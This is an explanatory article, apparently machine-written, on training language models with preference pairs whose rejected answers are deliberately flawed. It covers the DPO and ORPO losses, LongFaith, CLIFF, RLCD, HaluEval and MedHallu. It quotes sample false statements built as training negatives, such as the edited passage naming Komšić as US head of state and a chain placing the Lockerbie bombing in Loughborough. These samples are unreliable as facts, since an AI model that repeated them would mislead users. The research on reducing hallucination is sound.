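# Preference pairs with deliberately flawed answers: false claims, missing citations and contradicted documents as the rejected side

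## What a preference pair is and how training uses it

A preference pair is a training example for a language model. It consists of a prompt, a chosen answer that the model should learn to favour, and a rejected answer that it should learn to avoid. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library used in this kind of training, gives a very short example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". In most real pairs, each answer is a sentence or several paragraphs long.

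Usually a model writes both answers in response to the prompt, and a person or another model then picks the worse one. This rejected answer is a sampled negative. A developer can also produce the bad answer on purpose, for instance by changing a name in a correct summary, or by having a model answer a question about a document without giving it the document. An answer whose flaw the developer chose is a constructed negative. Developers use constructed negatives mainly to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to fluently and confidently state things that are false or that the documents they were given don't support.

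### What imitation leaves out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. No one has labeled the false statements in that text, which OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives as part of its explanation for invented facts. The technical paper behind the post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), shows that standard training would produce errors even if the text contained none. Labels would help only up to a point, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern and a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned.

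The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate them, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns, $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely. No bad answer appears in the formula. Strictly speaking, the probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the right token must lower some others, but nothing in the loss picks out the plausible falsehood as the thing to lower. A false sentence that shares most of its wording with the true one may well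 rise along with it.

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers in a public set of dialogue pairs. The likelihood of the rejected answers rose during training along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes ended up higher.

Those dialogue pairs concern helpfulness and harm more than truth. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) provides better evidence for plain factual questions. Hamdan and Yuret trained Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, on 6,615 grade-school science questions with their correct answers. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 60% to 66%, but the likelihood of the most tempting wrong answer hardly fell. They then trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers to the same questions, and had the system pick the option that the first copy rated highest relative to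 the second. Accuracy reached 81%, with most of the gain coming within the first few hundred wrong answers. So few examples cannot have taught the model much science, and Hamdan and Yuret infer that it already had the knowledge but did not distinguish it sharply from plausible alternatives.

The result is striking, but the tests cover only multiple-choice questions because the two-copy system cannot easily generate text. The wrong options in the test come from the same benchmark as those in training, so some of the gain may reflect how such options are usually worded.

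### The DPO loss

Preference training puts the bad answer into the loss itself. The older way of doing so trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss, known as DPO. Training starts from a fine-tuned model and keeps a frozen copy of it, the reference model. The loss compares the two models through a log ratio, computed for each answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

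$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma \big( \beta \, [\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)] \big) \Big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. $\rho(y)$ therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. With a small $\beta$, the likelihoods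 must move further to lower the loss by the same amount.

The formula comes from a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ for some reward $r$. Rafailov and colleagues start from the older method's goal of maximising reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference. For the model that best meets this goal, the reward equals $\beta \rho(y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves the expression above.

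At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.693. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the likelihood of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between the log ratios becomes $\log 4$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. If the chosen answer's likelihood instead halves and the rejected one's drops to an eighth of its starting value, the gap and the loss are the same. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while the good answer becomes less likely, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites several analyses in which this often happens.

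### The ORPO loss

Hong and colleagues wanted the penalty on bad answers without the frozen copy and without a separate round of fine-tuning beforehand. Their loss, odds ratio preference optimisation or ORPO, first averages the log-probability of an answer over its $m$ tokens,

$$\log P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and turns the result into odds, $\text{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = P_\theta(y \mid x) / (1 - P_\theta(y \mid x))$. The full loss is

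$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma \left( \log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the imitation loss from before, applied to the chosen answer, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the preference term. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for Mistral-7B and 0.2 for Llama-2-7B. Suppose the average token probability is 0.8 in the chosen answer and 0.6 in the rejected one. The odds are then 4 and 1.5, and the preference term is about 0.32, or 0.03 after multiplying by a weight of 0.1. The imitation loss is 0.22 per token, so ORPO trains mostly by imitation at these settings.

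Unlike DPO, ORPO contains the imitation term, which directly rewards the model for making the good answer likely. DPO rewards only a widening gap between the good and bad answers, measured from where the model started. ORPO does not measure drift from a starting point. The two losses also treat length differently. DPO in its original form uses the probability of the whole answer, while ORPO averages over tokens, which *RainbowPO* (2024), a comparison of such losses, classes as a form of length regularisation.

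Neither loss includes the reason the rejected answer is bad, which matters a good deal for constructed negatives. If the rejected answer contains a false date and is also shorter, training pushes against both the false date and the shortness, and only the choice of pairs can separate the two effects.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer can be false by failing on factuality, which is agreement with the world, or on faithfulness, which is agreement with the documents the model receives along with the question. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a table about a 45-year-old man who has a persistent cough and a diagnosis of pneumonia, with "antibiotics" listed under treatment. A model asked to put the table into a sentence writes that he is given amoxicillin. Doctors commonly prescribe amoxicillin for pneumonia, so the sentence may be true.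 It is still unfaithful because the table doesn't specify a drug, and that kind of addition could do harm in a medical record.

The reverse case also occurs, and some training sets include it by design. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) edited passages to contradict well-known facts. In one, the footballer Bobby Moore is an American citizen and Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The chosen answer is Komšić, as the passage implies, and the rejected answer is Charles III, as the real facts imply. Training on this pair rewards faithfulness to the passage over factuality. Whether that is desirable depends on how far one trusts the documents the model will be given in use.

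The same experiment roughly measures what the rejected answer contributes. Before training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct followed the edited passage on 35.8% of the single-step questions. Fine-tuning on the faithful answers alone raised this to 36.9%, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 69.7%. The gap is large, but fine-tuning changed the model so little that the baseline may not have been thorough. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a narrower benefit. It separates the effects of chosen and rejected answers in DPO. The rejected answers had no clear effect of their own on material like the training data, but they shaped the model's behaviour on unfamiliar material late in training, which may help explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

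### Where rejected answers come from

In the standard DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample two answers from the reference model for each prompt and have people choose the better one, so every rejected answer is one the model actually produced. A judge has to read both answers and find the error, which is slow for people and unreliable for software when the document is long and the error is subtle. Duong and colleagues say that they would ideally pick out unfaithful answers from their fine-tuned model's own outputs, but that they built them instead because automatic detection is too hard. The basic argument for building flawed answers is that the developer knows the flaw in advance, so no judge has to find it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LONGFAITH*, use the same principle to make flawed reasoning, by withholding the correct answer, the request for citations or the documents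 from the model that writes it.

Answers are also classified by who wrote them. An on-policy answer comes from the model being trained, in its current or starting state, and an off-policy answer comes from anything else. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of on-policy that includes only fresh samples from the current model, so supervised fine-tuning and DPO on a fixed set of pairs are both off-policy. According to the paper, the strength of off-policy data is that it exposes a model to behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself. The weakness is that mistakes that arise only in the model's own writing can go uncorrected.

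Constructed negatives are usually off-policy, but not always. A developer can instruct the model being trained to answer badly, so that it writes the rejected answer itself, though it might almost never give that answer when asked plainly. Sampled negatives can also be off-policy, since those in a public dataset may come from a different model. Rafailov and colleagues anticipated a problem when the pairs do not come from the reference model. They advise first training the reference model on the chosen answers, which reduces the mismatch for those answers but not for constructed rejected ones.

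### Two early methods

Training on deliberately false answers is older than DPO. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) used it to make news summaries more accurate, with false summaries from four sources. One reference summary reports an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire". Swapping in another place name from the article puts the owl in Bettisfield. Masking the name and letting a language model fill the gap puts it in a field in South Yorkshire. Having a summariser rewrite everything after "emaciated in" puts it in Nottinghamshire. Cao and Wang kept a refilled summary only if it contained a name found in neither the article nor the reference. The fourth source was the summariser's own output, wherever the model had low confidence in a name or number, which is close to today's sampled negatives.

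The training loss combined ordinary imitation with a contrastive term that drew the model's internal representations of correct summaries together and pushed those of false ones away. On XSum, a set of BBC articles, the summariser BART scored 33.09 on an automatic test of factual consistency after imitation alone, 33.30 when the false summaries came from name swaps and 33.35 when they came from its own low-confidence output. Those differences are tiny, but human raters found a larger difference. They judged summaries from the model trained with low-confidence output more factual than the imitation-only ones in 31% of comparisons and less factual in 7%, with the rest tied.

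In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) prompted LLaMA-7B to produce the bad answers. They gave it the same conversation twice, with a short note describing the assistant as harmless in one version and harmful in the other, and labelled the answer from the harmless version as preferred without reading either. The two prompts were otherwise as alike as possible, so that the answers would differ in little else. The researchers trained a preference model on the pairs and used it to guide reinforcement learning. DPO appeared only that year, and they left it for later work.

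The label in this method is likely, but not certain, to be correct. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that a model may misread the instruction, or by chance write the better answer under the worse prompt, and adds a scoring step for that reason. The RLCD preference model for harmlessness agreed with human labels only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The usual alternative, in which LLaMA-7B scored two ordinary answers, reached only 36%. Even an edit may fail to introduce an error. If an article names both a village and its county, swapping one for the other may leave the summary true.

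Yang and colleagues also tested how much the advance label helped by having the model relabel the same pairs. With LLaMA-7B as the judge, GPT-4 preferred the system trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With LLaMA-30B, the advantage largely disappeared, at 55% for harmlessness and 36% for story outlines. The advance label therefore helps most when the available judge is poor, and judges have improved a great deal since LLaMA-30B. But even a better judge gives no control over which flaw appears. A developer who wants thousands of answers that lack citations but are otherwise sound can produce them deliberately, whereas sampling yields whatever mistakes the model happens to make.

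## How the LongFaith dataset makes three kinds of flawed reasoning

LongFaith applies this kind of control to three flaws at once. Yang and colleagues (a different team from the Yang and colleagues behind RLCD) built it in 2025 to train models that answer questions from a stack of documents and show their reasoning. They saw three problems with earlier training data for this task. Its creators had not checked the reasoning against known answers, the reasoning lacked citations, and the models that wrote it often relied on parametric knowledge (what they remembered from their own training) instead of the documents. Yang and colleagues used each problem as the basis for one type of rejected answer.

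The questions come from MuSiQue, a collection of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles. A multi-hop question requires facts from several documents, and a reader usually needs one fact to know where to look for the next. Each question comes with 20 documents, a few of which contain the necessary facts while the rest are distractors. MuSiQue marks the supporting documents and supplies the correct answer, so a developer can choose whether to give a model either one.

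### Four chains for each question

One model, the generator, writes four chains of reasoning for each question. Call the question $Q$, the full set of 20 documents $D$, the supporting documents $F$ and the correct answer $A$. The chosen chain is

$$O_c = M_{\text{syn}}(P_{\text{coc}}, Q, F, A),$$

where $M_{\text{syn}}$ is the generator and $P_{\text{coc}}$ is a chain-of-citation prompt. The more familiar chain-of-thought prompt asks a model to reason step by step. Chain-of-citation prompting, which Yang and colleagues took from earlier work on multi-hop questions, adds a request to cite documents along the way, by number and in square brackets. The generator sees only the supporting documents, but these keep their numbers from the full set of 20, so the citations still point to the right places during training.

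The three rejected chains are

$$\begin{aligned}
O_m &= M_{\text{syn}}(P_{\text{coc}}, Q, D) && \text{(misinformation)}\\
O_{\text{cot}} &= M_{\text{syn}}(P_{\text{cot}}, Q, F, A) && \text{(without attribution)}\\
O_{\text{kc}} &= M_{\text{syn}}(P_{\text{cot}}, Q, A) && \text{(knowledge conflict)}
\end{aligned}$$

where $P_{\text{cot}}$ is a chain-of-thought prompt with no request for citations.

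The recipes overlap more than their names suggest. The misinformation recipe removes the answer, but it also replaces the few supporting documents with all 20, so the generator has to find the relevant ones itself. The knowledge-conflict recipe removes both the documents and the citation request. Only the recipe without attribution comes close to removing one thing, the citation request, but its printed prompt also omits the document numbers, so the generator could not have cited by number.

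A training pair consists of the prompt $(P_{\text{coc}}, Q, D)$, the chosen chain and a rejected chain. The prompt always includes the citation request and all 20 documents, regardless of what the generator was given. The pairs make up LongFaith-PO, which is used for preference optimisation. The chosen chains alone make up LongFaith-SFT. *LongCrafter* (2026), a later method for producing long-document training data, uses LongFaith-SFT as a fine-tuning baseline.

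### The Alanje example

Yang and colleagues print all four chains for one question, which asks when one country colonised another. The colonised country is the one that contains Alanje, and the coloniser is the one with an All Saints Church in a town known for a bombing by Gaddafi's Libya. To answer, a reader has to work out that Alanje is in Panama, that the town is Lockerbie in Scotland, and that the Company of Scotland founded a settlement in Panama in 1698, which is MuSiQue's answer.

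| Chain | Final answer | Right? | Citations | Documents used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1698 | Yes | Numbers in brackets | Supporting ones |
| Misinformation | 1903 | No | Numbers in brackets | All 20 supplied |
| Without attribution | 1698 | Yes | Documents named in words | Supporting ones |
| Knowledge conflict | 1698 | Yes | None | None |

Two of the three rejected chains reach the right answer because the generator had the answer in its prompt for both. Training a model to reject these two chains therefore doesn't teach it to avoid wrong final answers.

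The "without attribution" chain still attributes its claims. It refers to "the document on Alanje" and "the British Empire document", so a reader could look up every step. It has one small error, crediting the 1698 settlement to the Scottish Parliament, which had chartered the company that founded it, but the recipe wasn't designed to produce that error. It removed the bracketed citation numbers, which are useful because software can check them more easily than a title in the middle of a sentence. But if most of these chains look like this one, the pairs train a model to write numbers more than to support its statements.

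The knowledge-conflict chain is much more flawed than its label implies. With no documents to consult, the generator placed the Libyan bombing in Loughborough, England, in 1986. It then wrote that Spain had colonised Panama and that the United Kingdom had not, and concluded that the answer was probably 1698 because the prompt had supplied that date. Yang and colleagues call this a knowledge conflict because of the sentence about Spain, which comes from the generator's memory and appears nowhere in the documents. That sentence is true, but the generator made up the claim about Loughborough. A model could learn to reject this chain for its false claims, its broken logic or its lack of brackets.

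The misinformation chain is closer to being right. It includes the Scottish settlement and its date but rules them out because the venture failed, and instead gives a formal British colonisation after 1903, which never happened. It has a citation for the 1698 venture but not for the claim about 1903. The chain is useful as a rejected answer because it is plausible, cites real documents and goes wrong at a specific point.

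### Unchecked chains on both sides

That chain is misinformation only because the generator got the question wrong. When the generator answers correctly without help, the recipe still labels the chain as misinformation and rejects it. Yang and colleagues write that these chains may contain errors, but they describe no step that removes the correct ones. Comparing each final answer with MuSiQue's would identify most of them.

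LongFaith doesn't report how many rejected chains are correct, but results from one of its generators, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, give a rough idea. With the citation prompt and no extra training, the model included the correct answer somewhere in 64% of its responses to MuSiQue test questions. This figure overstates the problem because the test accepts any response that mentions the correct answer. The Alanje misinformation chain would pass, since it mentions 1698 before concluding with 1903. The training questions are also harder, with half of them needing four steps, compared with 18% of the test questions. Even so, the share of rejected chains that are correct is probably not negligible. When a rejected chain is correct, both answers in the pair are right and both have citations, so the preference label carries little information about truth.

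Nobody checks the chosen chains either. Yang and colleagues argue that supplying the answer and the supporting documents makes costly verification unnecessary. But the knowledge-conflict chain shows that a generator can reach a supplied answer through nonsensical reasoning. Having the documents makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In *LongForge*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) checked for unsupported reasoning steps in seven long-document training sets, including LongFaith. They took 1,000 samples from each set and had a model link every sentence of an answer to the passages or earlier sentences that support it. LongFaith had the most multi-step reasoning, with more than one step in 72.5% of its samples. Across the seven sets, 23.3% of steps did not follow from their inputs, and answers with longer written reasoning tended to have a larger share of unsupported steps (a rank correlation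 of −0.25 between depth and correctness). LongFaith is not one of the two sets with the worst reasoning, but some of its chosen chains very probably contain the kind of unsupported steps that the pairs are meant to discourage.

### The experiment

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on about 2,000 MuSiQue questions. They used ORPO with a preference weight of 0.1 and made one pass through the data, or about 64 weight updates at their batch size. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on only the chosen chains with the same settings. ORPO also trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, so the two runs differ only in whether they use the rejected ones.

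They tested each model on 500 questions from each of three sets. MuSiQue's questions take two, three or four steps, and those in 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki) take two or four. HotpotQA has mostly "bridge" questions, in which one fact leads to another, and some "comparison" questions about what two things have in common. Each question comes with 10 or 20 documents.

The scores come from three rules. Exact match requires the text after "The answer is" to be identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for the words the two share. Substring match gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response. If the reference is "1698" and the response ends with "The answer is in 1698", exact match gives 0, F1 gives 0.67 and substring match gives 1.

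These are the exact-match percentages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, as the generator:

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, citation prompt only | 19.0 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen chains | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Pairs with misinformation | 44.0 | 56.0 | 54.4 |
| Pairs without attribution | 43.6 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
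| Pairs with knowledge conflict | 41.4 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| Pairs with all three flaws | 46.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that every kind of pair beats fine-tuning and that the mixture beats them all. In this table the mixture does score highest, but the pairs without attribution score 2.2 points below fine-tuning on 2Wiki.

The gains from the single flaws could all be due to chance. Averaged over the three sets, the gain over fine-tuning is 1.6 points for misinformation, 1.1 for missing attribution and 1.4 for knowledge conflict. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and a difference between two scores has one of about 3 (somewhat less in practice, because both models answer the same questions). Averaging the difference over three sets reduces its standard error only to about 1.8. The mixture's average gain of 4.9 points is much less likely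 to be due to chance, although the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much scores vary between training runs.

It is also unclear why the mixture does so well. Each flaw may contribute its own share, since the three separate gains add up to 4.1. But if the mixture has the same number of pairs as the other sets, each flaw appears in only some of them, and one would expect a gain nearer the average of the three. Perhaps variety stops the model from relying on a single cue, such as brackets, which separate the chosen chain from two kinds of rejected chain but not from the misinformation chain. The mixture's advantage could also be partly due to chance.

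The paper describes the rejected side as a combination of the three chains, or a subset of them, and lists the mixture at 2,000 examples without giving proportions. That total suggests that the dataset does not repeat every question three times, once with each rejected chain. Such repetition would have given the model three times as much practice on the chosen chains, making the comparison with fine-tuning unfair.

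### Imitating the flawed chains

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on each kind of rejected chain as if it were a good answer, which helps show how flawed the chains are. Training on chains without attribution worked nearly as well as training on the chosen ones, with scores of 40.2 on MuSiQue, 51.8 on 2Wiki and 52.0 on HotpotQA. So citations in the training text add little to accuracy when a model just imitates that text. Across models trained on different amounts of data, those that cited the right documents more often also answered more questions correctly. Citing may have helped them answer, or more training may have improved both skills separately.

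Imitating the misinformation chains lowered the MuSiQue score from 40.6 to 30.4, so on the whole these chains contain more mistakes. But on the other two sets, imitating them gave slightly higher scores than imitating the chosen chains, with 55.8 on 2Wiki and 56.6 on HotpotQA. The difference is largest on HotpotQA's comparison questions, where imitating the misinformation chains led to 64.8% correct answers, compared with 37.5% for the chosen chains.

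Yang and colleagues trace this to the form of MuSiQue's answers, which are specific entities. When asked whether two films have directors from the same country, the model answered "India" instead of "yes". Chains that the generator wrote without the answer seem to instil this habit of naming an entity less strongly, so for these questions, supplying the correct answer made the preferred chains worse training data than the rejected ones. Preference training on all three flaws raised the comparison score to 53.4%, recovering much of the loss but not all of it.

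The knowledge-conflict chains produced the most uneven results. They halved the MuSiQue score to 20.0 but raised accuracy on 2Wiki's four-step questions from 71.4% to 88.6%. There are only 105 of those questions, but the 17-point gain is too large to be explained by sampling error. A training set's effect on these benchmarks evidently depends on more than how faithful its reasoning is.

### The choice of generator

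The results above come from the generator with the most favourable results for preference training. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three others: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the model they also trained), the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each cell gives the exact-match score after fine-tuning on the chosen chains, followed by the score after preference training on all three flaws.

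| Generator | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.4 → 41.2 | 59.4 → 57.4 | 54.6 → 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6 → 46.6 | 55.4 → 59.0 | 53.6 → 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.8 → 50.4 | 54.0 → 52.8 | 54.4 → 57.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.6 → 48.4 | 64.6 → 59.8 | 55.4 → 49.8 |

On MuSiQue, adding the rejected chains raises scores by 5.6 to 6.8 points with all four generators, and this consistency is good evidence of a real effect. On 2Wiki, preference training does worse than fine-tuning with three of the four generators, and with GPT-4o mini it also loses 5.6 points on HotpotQA. Averaged over the generators, the change is small, at −1.1 points on 2Wiki and +0.8 on HotpotQA. The training questions came from MuSiQue, so the benefit is reliable only on the kind of question the model trained on.

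Preference training did better on LongBench, a benchmark that includes versions of the same three question sets with longer documents. It beat fine-tuning on average F1 for the multi-document questions by 2 to 7 points with all four generators. Results on the single-document questions were mixed.

In the table, HotpotQA scores after preference training range over 8.8 points depending on the generator, compared with 1.8 after fine-tuning. This doesn't really support Yang and colleagues' other conclusion, that the choice of generator makes little difference to preference training. The table does show that a small open generator can be good enough. Averaged over the three sets, preference training reaches 54.7 with pairs from Qwen2.5-7B and 52.7 with pairs from GPT-4o mini. But fine-tuning on GPT-4o mini's chosen chains, with no rejected answers, reaches 53.9. A developer who can pay for a better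 generator for the good answers may gain about as much from that as from adding bad ones.

### How much of the improvement is answer format

Compared with the untrained model, preference training greatly improved F1 but barely changed substring match. With GPT-4o mini as the generator, F1 on MuSiQue rose from 25.8 to 60.5, while substring match rose from 64.2 to 66.4. On 2Wiki, F1 rose from 43.6 to 68.0 and substring match fell from 86.2 to 85.0. The untrained model usually had the correct answer somewhere in its response, but not as a short phrase after "The answer is", which is the form that scores well on F1. Every LongFaith chain ends that way, so a large part of the F1 gain comes from learning how to end a response.

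*Chunks as Arms* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same untrained Llama on some of the same LongBench questions, but with a prompt that asks for the reasoning and a concise answer under separate labels. With this prompt, the model scored 36.6 on LongBench's MuSiQue questions, compared with 11.8 under the citation prompt that Yang and colleagues used. On MultiFieldQA, a set of questions about single documents, it scored 44.3 instead of 7.0. LongFaith-PO scored 46.7 on MultiFieldQA, so the clearer prompt closed most of the gap between the untrained model and LongFaith-PO.

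Format doesn't explain all of the gains. After preference training, substring match rose from 41.0 to 52.0 on LongBench's MuSiQue questions and from 58.0 to 67.5 on its HotpotQA questions, which suggests that the model got better at finding the answer in longer material. The comparison between fine-tuning and preference training is also less affected by format, since both models learned from chains with the same ending.

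### Comparison with LongReward and SeaLong

LongReward and SeaLong, two earlier datasets for the same purpose, use sampled answers as the rejected side. LongReward has a language model judge the answers, and SeaLong favours answers that agree with the model's other attempts at the same question. Yang and colleagues trained Llama on 2,000 pairs from each. On MuSiQue, the F1 score was 3.3 with LongReward, 30.2 with SeaLong and 60.5 with LongFaith. By substring match, the scores are much closer, at 46.0, 60.4 and 66.4, and SeaLong leads LongFaith on 2Wiki (89.4 to 85.0) and HotpotQA (83.4 to 81.2).

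Yang and colleagues object that substring match counts a response as correct even if it mentions the right answer and then rejects it. In their example, the SeaLong model named the correct answer, Gabriel Narutowicz, the first president of Poland, but settled on János Áder of Hungary. The objection is fair, although SeaLong's responses were only 11% longer than LongFaith's on 2Wiki and 13% longer on HotpotQA, which leaves limited room for extra guesses.

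LongFaith's answer to the same question is correct, but one step in its reasoning doesn't follow from the step before. The question depends on where many expelled French Jews went. The model cited a document stating that they settled in what is now Germany, then treated Poland as the country they had moved to. Yang and colleagues present this response as a success. It also counts as one under exact match and F1, because neither metric measures reasoning.

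F1 understates accuracy when a response lacks the required ending. On LongBench's MuSiQue questions, LongReward scored 0.0 on F1 even though 37.5% of its responses contained the right answer. When Duan and colleagues trained Llama on the same three datasets and tested it with their own prompt, LongReward scored 41.4 on those questions, SeaLong 40.5 and LongFaith 49.2. LongFaith still led, but its margin over LongReward was about 8 points instead of 50.

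They ran the comparison on four models. These are the average F1 scores over five question sets:

| Model | Untrained | LongReward | SeaLong | LongFaith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3 | 33.7 | 26.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.6 | 40.0 | 37.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.3 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 39.5 |

LongFaith beat the other two on three models but trailed them on Qwen3-8B, the newest, where it lowered the average score by almost 5 points. Its effect also varied by kind of question. On Llama, LongFaith raised F1 from 36.6 to 49.2 on MuSiQue and from 65.5 to 72.8 on 2Wiki, but lowered it from 26.6 to 23.3 on NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, and from 32.2 to 22.4 on En.QA, whose texts average over 190,000 tokens. On Qwen3-8B, only the MuSiQue score improved. This may be because Qwen3-8B already reasoned better than the LongFaith chains,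 so imitating them made its reasoning worse.

This comparison warrants caution because Duan and colleagues were promoting their own method, LongMab, and had no particular reason to get the best out of LongFaith. They class LongFaith among the DPO methods, whereas Yang and colleagues used ORPO. Their description of its rejected answers also fits only the misinformation recipe, so their training data may not have contained all three flaws. The three datasets also differ in their questions, documents and writers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of building rejected answers instead of sampling them.

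One result does support LongFaith's claim to help with long documents. On multi-hop questions with 16,000 to 128,000 tokens of text, Duan and colleagues measured an average F1 of 26.2 after LongFaith training, compared with 22.0 without training, 24.6 with LongReward and 24.8 with SeaLong. LongFaith's training prompts are probably much shorter than reported. Yang and colleagues put them at roughly 10,000 tokens, but they appear to have counted characters, since their length for LongBench's MuSiQue prompts is 4.5 times the token count that Duan and colleagues give for the same set, and the ratio is similar for two other sets. If so, the training prompts average about 2,600 tokens, and the benefit carried over to texts up to 50 times as long.

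Duan and colleagues also show one of the LongFaith model's failures. The model was asked which province borders the one that contains Lago District, in Mozambique. It correctly placed the district in Niassa Province and cited the right document. It then reasoned that because the district borders Lake Nyasa and the lake is in Malawi, the neighbouring province must be Malawi, which is a country, not a province. The correct answer is Cabo Delgado. The passage that gives it was in the middle of the supplied text, and the model never cited it.

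## Invented false answers as the rejected side

LongFaith's misinformation chains are false only when the generator makes a mistake. To get a false answer every time, a developer can give a model a question and its correct answer, then ask for a wrong answer that a reader would believe. The older method is to edit a true answer, as Cao and Wang did when they changed an owl's location to another town. Both methods usually change a name, a number or a relation, such as what a drug does to a cell.

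HaluEval and MedHallu are public collections of deliberately false answers. Both began as tests of whether a model can spot such answers, and researchers later reused them as training pairs.

### HaluEval and MedHallu

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 10,000 false answers to HotpotQA questions, 10,000 false dialogue replies and 10,000 false summaries. The prompt for the questions contains the right answer and a passage with the relevant facts. It describes four ways to go wrong: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing a conclusion that the passage doesn't support. It also limits the false answer to about five words more than the right one. In the prompt's example, the road into a Kentucky forest changes from US Highway 60 to US Highway 70. In one finished item, a man's political party changes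 from Conservative to Labour.

ChatGPT writes two false answers to each question, under two versions of the instructions, and then chooses between them using a prompt to pick the correct answer. Both candidates are supposed to be wrong, so it should pick the more believable one. If one happens to be true, however, this step will tend to select it, and Li and colleagues describe no later check that would catch the mistake.

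Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, took more care over checking. Their 10,000 questions come from PubMedQA, where each answer is the conclusion of a medical research abstract. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the false answers with the abstract and the true answer in its prompt. Each one then had to pass two tests:

- **Believability.** Three other models see the question with the true and false answers, but without the abstract, and choose the more accurate one. The false answer passes if it fools at least one of them, and it counts as "hard" if it fools all three.
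- **Difference in meaning.** A small language model estimates whether each answer implies the other. If both implications score 0.75 or more, the two answers mean the same thing and the false one fails.

The pipeline sends failed answers back for rewriting. If several attempts fail, it keeps the candidate most similar to the true answer. This is risky because a candidate that failed for having the same meaning as the true answer is likely to be the most similar one.

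An answer can also pass the tests without being false. For the category of incomplete information, MedHallu gives the example "Penicillin kills bacteria" as an answer to how penicillin treats strep throat. The statement is true but incomplete. Another category, misinterpretation of the question, covers 76% of the collection, and its example is an accurate sentence about vitamin C that doesn't address the question.

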